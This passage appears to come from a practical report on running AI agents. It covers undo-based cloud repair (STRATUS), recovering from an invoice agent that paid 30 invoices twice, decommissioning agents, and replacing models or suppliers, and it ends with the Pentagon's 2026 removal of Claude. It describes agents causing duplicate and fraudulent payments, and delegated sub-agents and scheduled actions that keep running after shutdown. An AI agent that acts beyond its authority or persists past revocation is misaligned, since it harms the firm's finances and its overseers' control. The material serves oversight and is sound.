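STRATUS shows what undo can do when the agent controls the whole environment. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built it to repair faults in cloud services without human help. One agent detects a fault, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth undoes failed repairs. The system measures the severity of a state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

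where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service commitments, $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the $w$ terms are weights. A repair then goes as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the service has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

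The severity may rise during a repair. In one example, a software upgrade raises it from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, and the upgrade stays in place. In another, a faulty version raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

This is stricter than a saga because it requires exact restoration, not just an equivalent outcome. STRATUS tries to achieve this by rejecting commands that it can't undo or changing them into ones it can. When the agent asks to delete a file, for example, the software moves it to a backup volume instead. The cloud platform also keeps a record of each component's intended settings, so the undo agent can resubmit the old record.

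The tests ran on emulated cloud services. With GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed nine of the 13 faults (69%) in AIOpsLab, a benchmark for such agents, against 46% for the benchmark's own agent. When Chen and colleagues limited STRATUS to one attempt, it fixed two faults. When they let it retry without first undoing the failed attempt, it fixed three. Retrying therefore helped much only when each new attempt began from a clean state, though 13 faults is a small sample. The full version averaged 812 seconds per fault, against 73 for the single-attempt version, and cost $0.88 against $0.16.

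On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS fixed nine of 18 faults, but this result deserves less weight because in eight of the problems STRATUS benefited from the artificial fault disappearing when the affected component restarted. Chen and colleagues say that restarting might not work against a real, persistent fault. The models date from 2024, and a stronger one might get more repairs right at the first attempt, leaving less for the undo agent to do.

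The guarantee that a repair never leaves things worse is proved from assumptions, including that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. A lock enforces the second assumption among STRATUS's own agents, but if a human engineer changed the same setting during a repair, undoing the repair could overwrite that change, much as restoring a whole file did. Chen and colleagues also accept that effects on outside systems may need more complicated compensation.

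The severity measure is another obstacle to using the method in a finance office. A duplicate payment sets off no alert and takes no machine out of service, so STRATUS would count it as harmless. The invoice firm would need its own measure, such as the number of invoices paid more than once, and even then the undo agent could not get the money back. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, recommends safety properties that allow agents' actions to be rolled back, citing only STRATUS in support.

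### Thirty invoices paid twice

On Wednesday, a clerk finds the invoice firm's 30 duplicate payments, suspends the agent, stops it from restarting and matches the bank statement to the invoices. Exact restoration is impossible here, so the clerk has to go straight to compensation. The dates below assume that the ACH payments settled on Monday, that there is no public holiday, and that the firm's bank asks to be told of errors within a day of their discovery.

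| What went out | Amount | Who acts | By when | What the firm can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 duplicate ACH payments | $30,000 | The clerk instructs the firm's bank, which sends 20 reversals | The clerk by Thursday; the reversals must be available to the suppliers' banks by the following Monday | The full amount from any open account with enough money in it |
| ACH reversals that fail | Part of the $30,000 | The bank tries again, then asks the supplier's bank to return the payment; the clerk asks the supplier | New attempts by the same Monday; a return request gets an answer within ten banking days | Depends on the supplier and its bank |
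| 10 duplicate wires | $15,000 | The clerk asks each supplier for a refund or a credit | As soon as possible | Depends on the supplier |
| 30 duplicate emails | None | The clerk sends each supplier a correction | The same day | Suppliers keep the originals |

In its correction, the firm should tell the 20 ACH suppliers that a reversal is coming and that they should not send a refund. Otherwise, a supplier that notices the extra $1,500 may return it while the firm's bank is also reversing the payment, leaving the supplier $1,500 short. The firm should ask the ten wire suppliers to send a refund. Any supplier that has already applied the extra money to another open invoice should say which one, so that the firm doesn't pay that invoice again.

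Suppose 18 of the 20 reversals succeed, which brings back $27,000. The other two fail for lack of funds, and so do the second attempts. Of the ten wire suppliers, eight refund the money, one offers a credit against its next invoice and one doesn't reply. The firm has $39,000 back in cash and a $1,500 credit, which it can use only if it buys from that supplier again. Recovering the remaining $4,500 depends on three suppliers. Had the clerk found the duplicates two weeks later, the deadline for reversals would have passed, and recovering any of the $45,000 would have depended on the suppliers and their banks.

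The second payments left the bank account, so deleting their entries would make the books disagree with the bank statement. The clerk instead records that each supplier owes the firm $1,500 and clears the debt when the refund or credit arrives.

The record of residue lists each remaining item with a person responsible for it and a review date. For the invoice firm, the items are the emails the suppliers have read, the unused credit, the three missing payments, and anything the agent stored in memory while it was paying twice. The supplier that never replied stays on the list until it pays or the firm writes off the $1,500.

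## Taking an agent out of service

Once the invoice firm has dealt with the duplicate payments, it may decide to remove the agent for good. Decommissioning means removing the agent's credentials, schedules and connections as well as the agent itself, and few organisations have a formal process for it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and only 21% reported having one. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), which covers the same survey, reports that 19% were highly confident that they fully retire their agents. Token Security paid for the survey and helped to write the questions, and it had an interest in finding a problem because it sells software for controlling agents' access.

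### Finding out what relies on the agent

The first step is to audit what the agent does in practice. Bourgault of Concentrix told IT Brew to review the last 60 days of activity, including how people or programs activate the agent, which knowledge sources it uses and which other agents it interacts with. A 60-day review can miss rarer jobs. If the invoice firm's agent also prepares a list of suppliers for the tax return each January, an audit in June won't show that job, and the firm may not learn of it until the list is missing. The audit should therefore cover the agent's schedule as well as its logs.

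An audit can also reveal agents that nobody had listed. In the Token-funded survey, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so several times.

The second step is to map the people, workflows and other agents that rely on the agent. Bourgault suggests using the inventory that many IT departments already keep of their systems and connections. Dependencies that fail quietly are the most likely to be missing from it. For example, if a cash forecast reads a spreadsheet that the agent fills in, the forecast will keep running after the agent is removed, and the only sign of a problem will be a figure that stops changing.

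Stopping an agent can trigger other programs. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with shutting down agents under test, gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. At the invoice firm, this could be a monitoring program that launches a second copy of the agent. The firm would have to disable that program before stopping the agent.

### An owner, a warning and a replacement

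One person should be responsible for removing the agent and have authority over all the systems involved. This is difficult when finance relies on the agent's work, IT runs its account and purchasing holds its contract. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording an owner before the agent gets any credentials. Many organisations have not done so. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that found fragmented ownership of agents' access. Typical signs of an agent without an owner are a monthly API bill that no budget holder recognises and a request to revoke access that nobody feels entitled to approve.

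The owner then tells users when the agent will stop, how the work will continue and whom to contact. It is easy to warn only the people who instruct the agent and forget those who receive its output. The invoice firm's suppliers, for example, may be used to getting an automatic answer to "when will you pay?" and will start telephoning the clerks when it stops.

The replacement, whether a person, an ordinary program or another agent, has to be working before the agent stops. Running both side by side for a period lets the firm compare their results, but if the clerks and the agent can both release payments, they may both pay the same invoice. Only one of them should hold payment rights at any time.

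### Disabling before deleting

A firm can test its dependency map by disabling the agent, because it can switch the agent back on if something breaks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), partly to avoid confusing revoking an agent's access with deleting its records. The invoice firm might keep the agent suspended through at least one month-end, when most of the forgotten reports fall due.

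An agent's suspension needs an end date. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that if an administrator only revokes an agent's access, the agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the accumulated permissions of such leftover agents "retirement debt".

Stopping the main program may not stop everything it started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that delegates tasks to others, called sub-agents, which keep running after someone terminates it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out how little the usual signs of a shutdown establish:

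| Sign | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The software confirms a cancellation | It accepted the request or tried to stop the task | Work already passed to other programs continues |
| The agent's program exits | That one program has stopped | Remote tasks, queued messages and scheduled jobs run |
| The issuer revokes a token | Services that check with the issuer refuse that token | Other credentials derived from it still work, and so do requests a service has already accepted |

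Zhu and Wang also ran a small set of simulated shutdowns in which an action was already scheduled when the shutdown began. The action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in one that only stopped the agent's authority from being renewed or extended. It failed in the four runs where the receiving service had also been told to refuse anything under the old authority. They designed the scenarios themselves and involved no real provider, so the runs show how the problem can occur but not how common it is. For the invoice firm, this means asking the bank to reject payments submitted under the agent's user name and checking those already in the bank's queue. Otherwise, a payment that the agent scheduled for Friday can leave the account even if the firm shuts the agent down on Wednesday.

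### Revoking each credential and schedule

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual scheme in which revoking an agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including its sub-agents' credentials. Without such a scheme, someone has to find each account, key, token and trust setting and revoke it in the system that issued it.

The common obstacle is a shared API key. Suppose the invoice agent and the firm's online shop use the same key for a currency-rate service. Revoking the key would stop the shop from showing prices in euros, but until it is revoked, any copy the agent kept will still work. The firm should give the shop a new key, check that the shop works, and then revoke the old one. Disabling the agent first helps to reveal that a key is shared, because if the provider's usage page still shows calls on it, either something else is using the key or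 the agent is still running. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that each agent should have its own key, which avoids the problem.

Agents also use access granted to people. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), which the access-management vendor Aembit distributes, more than half of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for humans or other systems. If the invoice agent uses a clerk's account, disabling the account locks the clerk out too, so the firm has to change the password and end any open sessions instead. A third of respondents didn't know how often their organisation replaces agents' credentials, which suggests that many would struggle to list those credentials.

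Sub-agents can be shared too. If one also works for the sales team, deleting it stops legitimate work, but leaving it untouched may let it keep the invoice agent's rights. Zhu and Wang propose explicitly moving the sub-agent under the sales team's authority and withdrawing its other rights.

The schedules come last in this step. They include timers, queued retries and webhooks. A webhook is a message that one system sends automatically to another when something happens. A forgotten webhook usually shows up as a stream of error messages from a system that is still trying to start the agent.

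### Archiving the records and checking for activity

The archive should hold the agent's instructions, memory, tool list and logs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises isolating a faulty agent and capturing its records before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence. People sometimes paste keys into instructions, so archiving after revocation means the archived copies will be useless to a thief. But some logs can be opened only with the agent's own account or a paid subscription, and the firm has to export those before it closes the account. Otherwise, the gap may go unnoticed until an auditor asks about a payment.

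Someone can then delete the agent's account, remove its name from access lists and transfer the files it owned. The owner's final check is to look for sign-ins, API calls, messages and payments under the old identities, over a period longer than the agent's longest schedule. Zhu and Wang allow three results: no remaining authority, known remaining authority, and cannot tell. If an outside service supplies no usable records, the result is "cannot tell", even if the service appears inactive. Two empty queues do not prove that no messages remain, because one may be in transit between them.

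Logs also can't show how the agent has influenced people. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that a retired system can still affect decisions. At the invoice firm, the clerks might keep copying the ledger codes the agent chose for each supplier, including the wrong ones.

### Pausing, narrowing or demoting the agent

Organisations can often fix the problem without removing an agent completely. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends narrowing an agent's authority, on terms agreed in advance, where ending it would cause significant loss. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that many companies reduce agents to assistants that only suggest actions, or limit them to narrowly defined tasks such as sorting internal support requests, though it gives no count.

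The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) sorts agents into four levels, which serve as a scale for demoting them. At the lowest level, an agent only reads information and reports to the user who asked. At the second, it drafts or recommends, and people carry out every action. At the third, it carries out each action after a person approves it. At the fourth, it acts alone within set limits.

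The table applies the options to the invoice firm, whose two clerks together have about 333 hours a month. The figures are based on one minute to release a payment and five minutes to check, enter and pay an invoice using the agent's suggestion.

| Option | What the agent still does | What the clerks must do each month | Access left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Nothing | All 4,000 invoices; they can manage 1,333 | All of it, unless the firm revokes it separately |
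| Remove payment rights | Drafts and posts entries | Release 4,000 payments, about 67 hours | Mailbox and ledger |
| Demote to assistant | Reads invoices and suggests entries | Check, enter and pay 4,000 invoices, about 333 hours | Read-only |
| Remove fully | Nothing | All 4,000 invoices; they can manage 1,333 | None, if the final check is clear |

A pause suits a short investigation. Removing payment rights is the cheapest remedy for the duplicate payments and leaves the clerks most of their time for checking, whereas demotion takes up all their time. Shiva Varma, a Gartner analyst, warns that approvals can degrade under time pressure and create a false sense of safety. Whichever option the firm chooses, it has to change the agent's permissions, because an instruction to "only suggest payments" leaves the payment credential working.

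If an agent is compromised, the firm should revoke all its access at once and accept the disruption, because an attacker can use any access left in place.

### How often organisations withdraw agents

The most widely quoted figure comes from Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure to businesses. Sinch (2026) announced that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI customer communications agent because of a governance failure. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the respondents were 2,527 directors, vice-presidents and top executives in ten countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An independent panel recruited them, and Sinch excluded organisations with no plans to use AI in customer communications.

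Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports survey answers on whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". About 31% of respondents said yes because of leaked personal data, 21% because of false statements or risk to the brand, 17% because they could not audit the agent and 6% for another governance reason. About 23% said no. Withdrawing a single agent briefly or returning it to an earlier version counts as a yes, so these figures do not show the share of agents that organisations removed.

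It is also unclear which enterprises the 74% withdrawal figure covers. The press release applies it to all enterprises, but Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) applies it to those that had deployed agents. Only 62% had a live agent, so if they are the base, about 46% of the whole sample reported a withdrawal. The figure also varies by respondent, with 77% of technical leaders reporting a withdrawal compared with 69% of business leaders.

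Among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature, 81% had withdrawn an agent. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals more failures. That is plausible, but organisations with mature safeguards may also run more agents and so have more chances to withdraw one. Sinch's data on financial services gives some support to this, because firms with more mature safeguards were further along in deployment. Sinch also stresses that 91% of organisations that had withdrawn an agent had evaluated, or were evaluating, a new communications provider. However, Sinch sells in that market, and the share across the whole sample was 86%.

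People often quote two Gartner forecasts together. Gartner (2025) predicted that organisations would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Most such projects were early experiments at the time, so cancelling one need not mean withdrawing an agent from regular use. In May 2026 Gartner predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents after production incidents exposed gaps in governance. The similar percentages don't corroborate each other, because the first is a share of projects and the second is a share of enterprises, including those that only demote an agent. Gartner's 2026 announcement also doesn't include the method behind its figure.

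*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) gives an independent count of abandonments, though it covers AI systems of every kind. Chappidi and Singh searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that organisations had abandoned, 77 of them after deployment. The count excludes systems that later came back, which Sinch's question includes. The 91 cases are about 4% of the entries, but this is not a withdrawal rate either, because the repository records publicised controversies and omits the many systems that run or disappear without attention. The paper also reports a survey of 28 practitioners, which collected 12 cases of abandonment, most of them before deployment, and five in which the practitioner thought the organisation should have stopped but it carried on.

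A high rate of withdrawal is therefore hard to interpret. Removal may be easy because firms kept their staff and could return to the old process within a day, or firms may have deployed agents hastily and discovered the faults while the agents were serving customers. Sinch's results provide some evidence that withdrawal burdens staff, since 35% of respondents named a surge in work for human support staff as the main consequence of an agent's failure. A low rate is also ambiguous. A firm with two clerks left might answer "no" to Sinch's question because its agent works well, or because it cannot process 4,000 invoices without the agent.

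## Replacing the model or the supplier

A firm that cannot do its work without an agent can still replace the model behind it. It may move to its supplier's next version or to another company's model, often on a date the supplier sets. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4, o1 and several other models on 23 October 2026, after 184 days' notice. Customers start other replacements, as the US Defense Department did with Claude.

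*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines how developers cope with such shutdowns. Kim searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date. Two people read a sample and classed 40% of the late moves in it as repairs to a live service and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no fault.

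### What the firm can carry over

| Component | Does it move? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (the agent's written instructions) | The text moves, but its effect may change | Each model responds to the same words in its own way |
| Tool connections | Mostly, if they follow an open protocol | The software on the ledger's side doesn't depend on the model, but credentials and supplier-specific connectors do |
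| Evaluation sets (past cases with correct answers) | Yes | They belong to the firm and contain nothing specific to a model |
| Fine-tuned models | No, though the training examples move | The extra training adjusted one particular model's weights |
| Embeddings and vector indexes | Only together with the embedding model that made them | Numbers from two embedding models are not comparable |
| Memory | Readable notes move | Another model may give them more or less weight |
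| Logs | Yes, if the firm exports them before the account closes | They are ordinary records, though formats differ |
| Approvals | No | Reviewers approved a particular model from a particular supplier |

Fine-tuning means training a model further on the firm's own examples. The tuning works only on the original model, and a supplier that keeps its weights private usually won't hand over the tuned version. If the firm tuned an open-weight model, which anyone can download, it can take the tuned version to another hosting company.

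An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a vector index stores many of them so that software can find similar texts. The invoice firm's agent might use one to look for earlier invoices that resemble a new one. Changing the agent's main model leaves the index usable, because a separate embedding model produced it. But if the firm leaves a supplier that provides both models, it has to process every stored invoice again, which for three years of invoices means 144,000 documents. It also has to reset its cut-offs, because a rule that flags possible duplicates above a similarity of 0.9 may flag far too many, or almost none, with a new embedding model.

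Memory is harder to judge, because a file can be transferred intact and still lose its influence on the new model's behaviour. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gave three models the same stored state and measured how often each still followed its instructions after being pressured not to. In two of the three pairs of models, the rates differed by more than chance, by 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points. The stored state influenced Gemma most and GLM hardly at all. The invoice firm should also read the notes before transferring them and leave out the one that exempts a vendor from purchase-order checks.

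Approvals can take longer than any of the technical work. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how their employer Verint, which sells customer-service software, chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku. Verint's internal review ruled out many models before testing began, because of possible bias, licensing terms, rules on where data may be stored, or the cost of hosting. An agent's permission to act alone also needs a new review. If the invoice firm let its agent release payments unsupervised after a year without serious errors, that year is evidence only about the old model.

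Kim's data give a rough idea of how the work grows with the number of parts. The median change added 6 lines of code where an application only sent prompts, 63 where it used tools or agents, 155 where it searched stored documents and 693 where it used a fine-tuned model. In a smaller sample checked by people, the last three kinds took between 224 and 411 lines. These counts leave out testing and approval, and most of the projects on GitHub are much smaller than a company's finance system.

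### Why the same prompt behaves differently on another model

A prompt never spells out everything, and a model fills the gaps according to its training, so the same prompt can work differently on another model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Tursio, a company whose software turns plain-language questions into database queries. Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but without changes they passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

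The failures came largely from rules the prompts had left unstated. GPT-4-32k put results in date order without being told when a question asked about a trend "over time", but GPT-4.1 often did not. GPT-4.1 also misread a column named TIMES_LATE as a date or time. GPT-4.5-preview added remarks about what it could not find, and Tursio's software could not process them. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 warns that the model follows explicit instructions more closely and infers unstated rules less. After Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts to state the rules, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

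Both perfect scores should be discounted somewhat because Tursio used the same tests to tune its prompts. It stabilised the old prompts on GPT-4-32k, which made a drop on any other model likely, then adjusted the new ones until GPT-4.1 passed. Tripathi and colleagues accept that such tests can't show whether an application is ready for a new model, and built a further set of 110 questions from customers' real queries.

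Other research supports this, though the average effect can be small. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the others, where it lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. Earlier studies summarised in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) found that the best prompt templates do not transfer even between models in the same family.

In Verint's case, by contrast, Casey and colleagues tried manual rewriting, Amazon's prompt-optimisation tool and a third, automated method on one candidate model, and none clearly beat the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. Their test sets were too small to reliably detect a modest gain. The task may also matter, since Verint's prompt told the model to answer only from supplied documents and so left it less to infer than Tursio's did. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester told IT Brew, in *AI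 agents are making vendor switching messier*, that more precise prompts make different models more likely to behave alike. For the invoice firm, this means writing down what the present model does without being told, such as holding an invoice whose bank details have changed.

Kim found that some replacement models rejected a setting the old model had accepted, such as a limit on output length, so changing the model's name was not enough to restore the service.

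### Moving to the new model

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a test set, with correct answers, before trying any new model.
2. Run the old and new models on it side by side, several times each.
3. Compare their errors by what the errors cost.
4. Move live work to the new model in stages.
5. Keep the old set-up ready to take the work back.

The invoice firm can build its test set from its logs, using perhaps 1,000 past invoices with extra examples of credit notes, duplicates and changed bank details. A clerk should decide the correct answers. If the firm uses the old agent's output instead, it will count the old agent's mistakes as correct and mark down any model that avoids them.

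Verint tested candidate models on 51 of its own questions and 400 from two public collections. It first dropped two candidates that couldn't keep to the required output format, though a similar fault in Qwen3-32B disappeared once the prompt included examples. A program then graded the answers, and three people checked 146 of them to estimate how often the program was wrong. The best grading method accepted an estimated 38% of wrong answers to Verint's own questions, but that estimate is based on only 14 wrong answers. Casey and colleagues accounted for this error rate when comparing the models. They estimated that Qwen3-32B was about 10 percentage points more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku on Verint's questions, with a 90% interval from 4 to 16. Qwen3-32B was also cheaper and faster. Verint chose it as the main replacement and Nova 2 Lite for work that involved files.

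A new model can score higher on average and still do worse on some cases. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not explain the fall. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 on a test of following instructions, but was reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes fail, so this percentage would be lower on work a model almost always gets right.

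The measured change also depends on how strictly the test is marked. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the same test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking and by 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences of format. The strict figure is more relevant to a firm whose ledger rejects entries with a misplaced comma.

During the side-by-side run, the new agent should not have permission to post or pay invoices. Suppose the invoice firm gets the results below on its 1,000 invoices. The figures are invented, but the cost of a duplicate is based on the firm's earlier mishap. It is the average of $150 per duplicate that the firm failed to recover, plus $50 for a clerk's time.

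| Error | Cost of each | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ledger account | $10 | 30 | 12 |
| Duplicate paid | $200 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment to a fraudster's account | $1,500 | 0 | 1 |
| All errors | | 32 | 15 |
| Total cost | | $700 | $2,020 |

The new model makes fewer than half as many errors, but they cost almost three times as much. One fraudulent payment could be bad luck, so the firm should repeat the fraud cases before rejecting the model. It should also weight the total by how often each kind of invoice arrives in practice, because difficult invoices are overrepresented in the test set. Verint similarly treated "I don't know" as better than a confident wrong answer and counted the two separately.

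Live work can then move in stages, for example 5% of invoices for a month, then 25%, then all of them. The firm should divide the work by supplier, so that one agent sees all of a supplier's invoices and can spot duplicates. A quiet first month proves little. If the new model makes a serious error with probability $p$ on each invoice, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ invoices is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

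If the new agent averages one serious error per 1,000 invoices, the firm has an 18% chance of seeing one among the first month's 200 invoices and a 63% chance among the second month's 1,000. A clerk should therefore keep releasing the agent's payments at first. At a minute each, releasing 200 payments takes less than three and a half hours.

To be able to return to the old model, the firm needs to keep the old prompt, settings, index and a copy of the memory, and have the new agent write its notes somewhere else. It can return only while the supplier still runs the old model. Two weeks of testing, two months of partial use and a month with the old model on standby come to about 104 days. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice of a retirement, and OpenAI promises six months for its generally available models. With 60 days' notice, the firm would have to shorten the stages or start before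 the notice arrives.

Few developers seem to leave enough time to switch models. For Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic retired on 60 days' notice, 86% of moves to another model came after the shutdown, against about 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Only 4.5% of the messages that developers attached to their changes mentioned an evaluation suite. Kimberly Bloomston of 6sense, a sales-software company, told IT Brew that because the company keeps a store of evaluations, it can swap models by rerunning existing tests. Once the old model has gone, an organisation can only switch to another model that has already passed those tests or return the work to the clerks.

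An organisation may also not notice that it has moved too late. In about 8% of the genuine cases, the application's error handling hid the failure. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything.

### How easily firms switch in practice

The main argument against worrying about lock-in is that customers often change models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February.

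Much of this movement is upgrading to a newer model from the same supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models hardly fell. Similarly, in Kim's GitHub data, only 8% of moves that named a new model went to a different supplier, and another 16% added a second supplier alongside the first. Developers whose application had broken were no more likely than others to switch suppliers.

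Organisations also move between suppliers. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30% of their tokens (the units of text by which suppliers charge) to Chinese models in every week from 8 February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. According to OpenRouter, the open Chinese models are 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones. Some of the increase may come from new applications that started on a Chinese model, rather than from existing ones that switched. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, which Lisk (2026) gives as a reason for studying it in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*.

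On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms put over 90% of their usage on a single model. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a firm using two models probably still had one supplier. The paper reporting these figures has four authors, three of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models, though the finding does little to promote either company.

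Switching AI suppliers is often harder than executives expect. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a survey of 542 US executives and decision-makers whose organisations pay for at least one AI supplier. The survey company Centiment ran it from 30 January to 6 February 2026. Of the respondents, 89% believed they could switch suppliers within four weeks. Two-thirds had already tried to migrate. Of those, 42% described the move as smooth, and the other 58% said it had failed or had taken significantly more effort than expected.

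The two results don't strictly conflict, because a move can take three weeks and still be difficult. Flanigan also doesn't separate failed moves from laborious ones, or say what respondents had switched, which could be anything from a chat assistant to an agent with payment rights. The sponsor, Zapier, sells software for connecting applications to interchangeable models, so it gains if switching looks hard without help. IBM, another vendor, found that 71% of executives would have difficulty switching models or suppliers today. iStart's *AI promise meets lock-in reality* reports that, in the same research, 75% of those who had switched or tried to switch called it difficult, citing data portability, compliance and the need to validate the new model.

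The model itself may be easier to replace than the systems built around it. Frank Nagle's research suggests that firms could save billions by using open models, but he told MIT Sloan that his estimate leaves out switching costs, which arise because people build a whole ecosystem around an existing model. Many firms now want a router, software that sends each request to whichever model the firm selects. According to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026), the payments company Stripe has agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. Fortune (2026) describes a chief information officer who learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might not be available on Monday.

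A router would let that officer redirect requests over the weekend, but it can't show whether the substitute does the job. In Kim's data, 70% of applications that already had such a layer still moved after the shutdown, compared with 72% of those without one. The median fix added 20 lines in applications with a layer and 8 in those without, which doesn't support Kim's conclusion that the layer makes the fix smaller. However, larger applications may be more likely to have a layer, which could explain the difference.

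### Open protocols and platform rules

Open protocols reduce the work of reconnecting an agent to other software. Without a common standard, three AI applications and five business systems could need 15 separate connectors. With MCP, each application and each system needs one piece of software, eight in all, and the ledger's connector keeps working when the firm changes the model. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents a common way to describe what they can do and pass tasks to one another. If another agent requests payment dates from the invoice agent through A2A, it can send the same requests to a replacement.

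Neither protocol carries over the old agent's access rights, so an administrator has to grant them again. The protocols also don't ensure that two models will use a tool in the same way. A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so the firm has to repeat its tests even if every connection works immediately.

The owner of the business software can also refuse the connection. According to Bain's *The Architecture Decisions Only CFOs Can Make*, SAP requires approval before outside agents may operate on its systems, while ServiceNow opens its platform to any agent and charges by usage. If the invoice firm keeps its ledger in SAP, a new supplier's agent may need approval even if its connector works well, and any wait would add to the 104 days. Bain, a consultancy that advises on such decisions, doesn't say how long approval takes or what SAP requires, and it says terms across the industry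 are still changing. Using the software vendor's own agent may avoid the need for approval, but Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer of the drug company Sanofi, told IT Brew that such agents often work only within their vendor's platform.

Usage charges can also change which model is cheapest. If the invoice agent makes eight calls per invoice, or 32,000 a month, it would cost $1,600 a month at an invented price of five cents a call. Running two agents side by side would nearly double that during the comparison. A cheaper model that needs 12 calls per invoice would raise the bill to $2,400 a month, so the firm should count calls as well as errors during the test.

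## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The US Defense Department had to replace Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, during a war in 2026. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude. On 5 October, a little over seven months later, an official said it had stopped. Most of the evidence comes from press interviews, many of them anonymous, and from internal memos that reporters obtained.

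Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military use. In the lawsuits that followed, a California court in August struck down one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a security risk, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2–1 on 25 September (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

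### Three deadlines

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks until early 2026 (Scientific American, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

Hegseth gave his order one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. He formally determined on 3 March that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon announced this on 5 March. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the move was widely criticised because Congress had meant the label for threats from foreign adversaries.

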